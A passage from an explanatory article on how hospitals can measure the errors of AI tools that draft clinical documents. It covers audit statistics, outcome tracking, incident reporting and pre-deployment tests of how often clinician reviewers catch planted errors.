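Audits are better at detecting a sudden rise in errors than at confirming that the error rate is low. If an auditor finds no errors in n signed letters, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 letters. If an AI errs in one of every 200 letters and clinicians catch 60% of its errors, one signed letter in 500 will be wrong, and an audit of 300 letters can't confirm a rate that low. But if a software update raised the share of signed letters with errors to one in 50, the chance of finding no errors in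 300 letters would be only about one in 400.

Tracking patients' outcomes can reveal errors that both the reviewer and the auditor missed. A screening programme can count interval cancers, and a clinic can count patients who return within a week with the same complaint. These counts take time to collect, and they don't separate the AI's errors from the ordinary course of disease. Angus and colleagues point out that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting, so a good result at one hospital may not hold at another. They want health systems to have better methods for measuring effectiveness and a nationally representative source of data to learn from. Cost is an obstacle because insurers don't pay for most uses of AI, and when they do, the payment doesn't cover the full cost.

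Incident reports are cheaper. AHRQ advises hospitals to add AI categories to their reporting systems, define what counts as an AI-related safety event and compare a tool's real performance with the vendor's figures. But doctors can't report errors they didn't notice, so reports will miss the cases in which review failed. A rise in reports may also mean only that staff have become better at reporting. Patients can catch some of the errors that doctors miss. AHRQ suggests that a patient who knows that AI helped write her visit summary can act as another "human in the loop". She may well be the first to notice that the summary lists a drug she has never taken.

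### Testing reviewers before patients are involved

A hospital or manufacturer can measure a catch rate before the software goes into use. If 20 clinicians each review 100 outputs, five of which contain errors, the test includes 100 errors, slightly more than the 92 needed for a margin of error of ten percentage points. At a minute per output, each clinician needs less than two hours. The clinicians should be similar to the people who will use the product, and they should work with the interruptions and time limits of an ordinary day.

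The hospital should decide in advance what catch rate it needs. If the AI makes an error in one of every 200 outputs and the hospital will accept one in 1,000 after review, reviewers have to catch 80% of the errors. A measured catch rate of 60%, give or take ten points, would be too low. The hospital could then change the design, buy a more accurate system or stop describing review as the safeguard.

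A pass would be less conclusive than a fail, because errors would be ten times as common as in practice and participants would know that someone was watching. The simulated catch rate is therefore probably close to the best a hospital can expect. Regulators could still require manufacturers to publish this rate beside the software's sensitivity and specificity. A hospital could then plant the same errors in its own clinics. If its doctors caught far fewer of them than the manufacturer's testers did, the hospital would have good reason to look at their workload before blaming the doctors or the software.
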